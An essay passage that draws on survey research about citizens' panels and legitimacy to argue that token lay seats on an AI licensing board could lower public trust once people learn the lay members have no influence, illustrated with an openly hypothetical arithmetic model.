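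Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) ran the closest test, an Irish survey experiment reported in *Scaling Up?*. They noted that earlier research on citizens' panels had ignored the possible damage when politicians don't follow a panel's advice, and they compared panels whose advice politicians followed with panels whose advice they didn't. The second case resembles a licensing board rejecting an assembly's report. It is less like a lay member who argues, votes and loses, since people may regard losing a fair vote as normal.

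Other research suggests that people care less about having influence over decisions than reformers hope. Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports two experiments in which respondents found favourable decisions much more acceptable than unfavourable ones, while having influence over the decision generally made no difference. Peter Esaiasson, a political scientist at the University of Gothenburg, and his co-authors found that people do reward politicians for listening and explaining, provided they are convinced that the politicians paid attention, but that those who lost were very reluctant to believe this. The citizens who most need convincing that an AI board gave its lay members a fair hearing would therefore be the least likely to accept the board's word for it.

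Whether empty seats lower trust overall depends on how many people find out. Suppose that lay seats raise acceptance by two points among people who know only that the seats exist, and lower it by six among people who learn that the lay members never affect anything. If a share *s* of the public learns this, the average change is

$$2(1-s) - 6s = 2 - 8s$$

The seats then do harm once more than a quarter of the public knows. Both figures are invented, and nobody has measured the second for a licensing board. Most people will never read a regulator's minutes, so the public might not find out for years. But journalists, campaigners and developers who were refused a licence do read them, and one of them would probably publish the voting record on the day a licensed model did serious damage.
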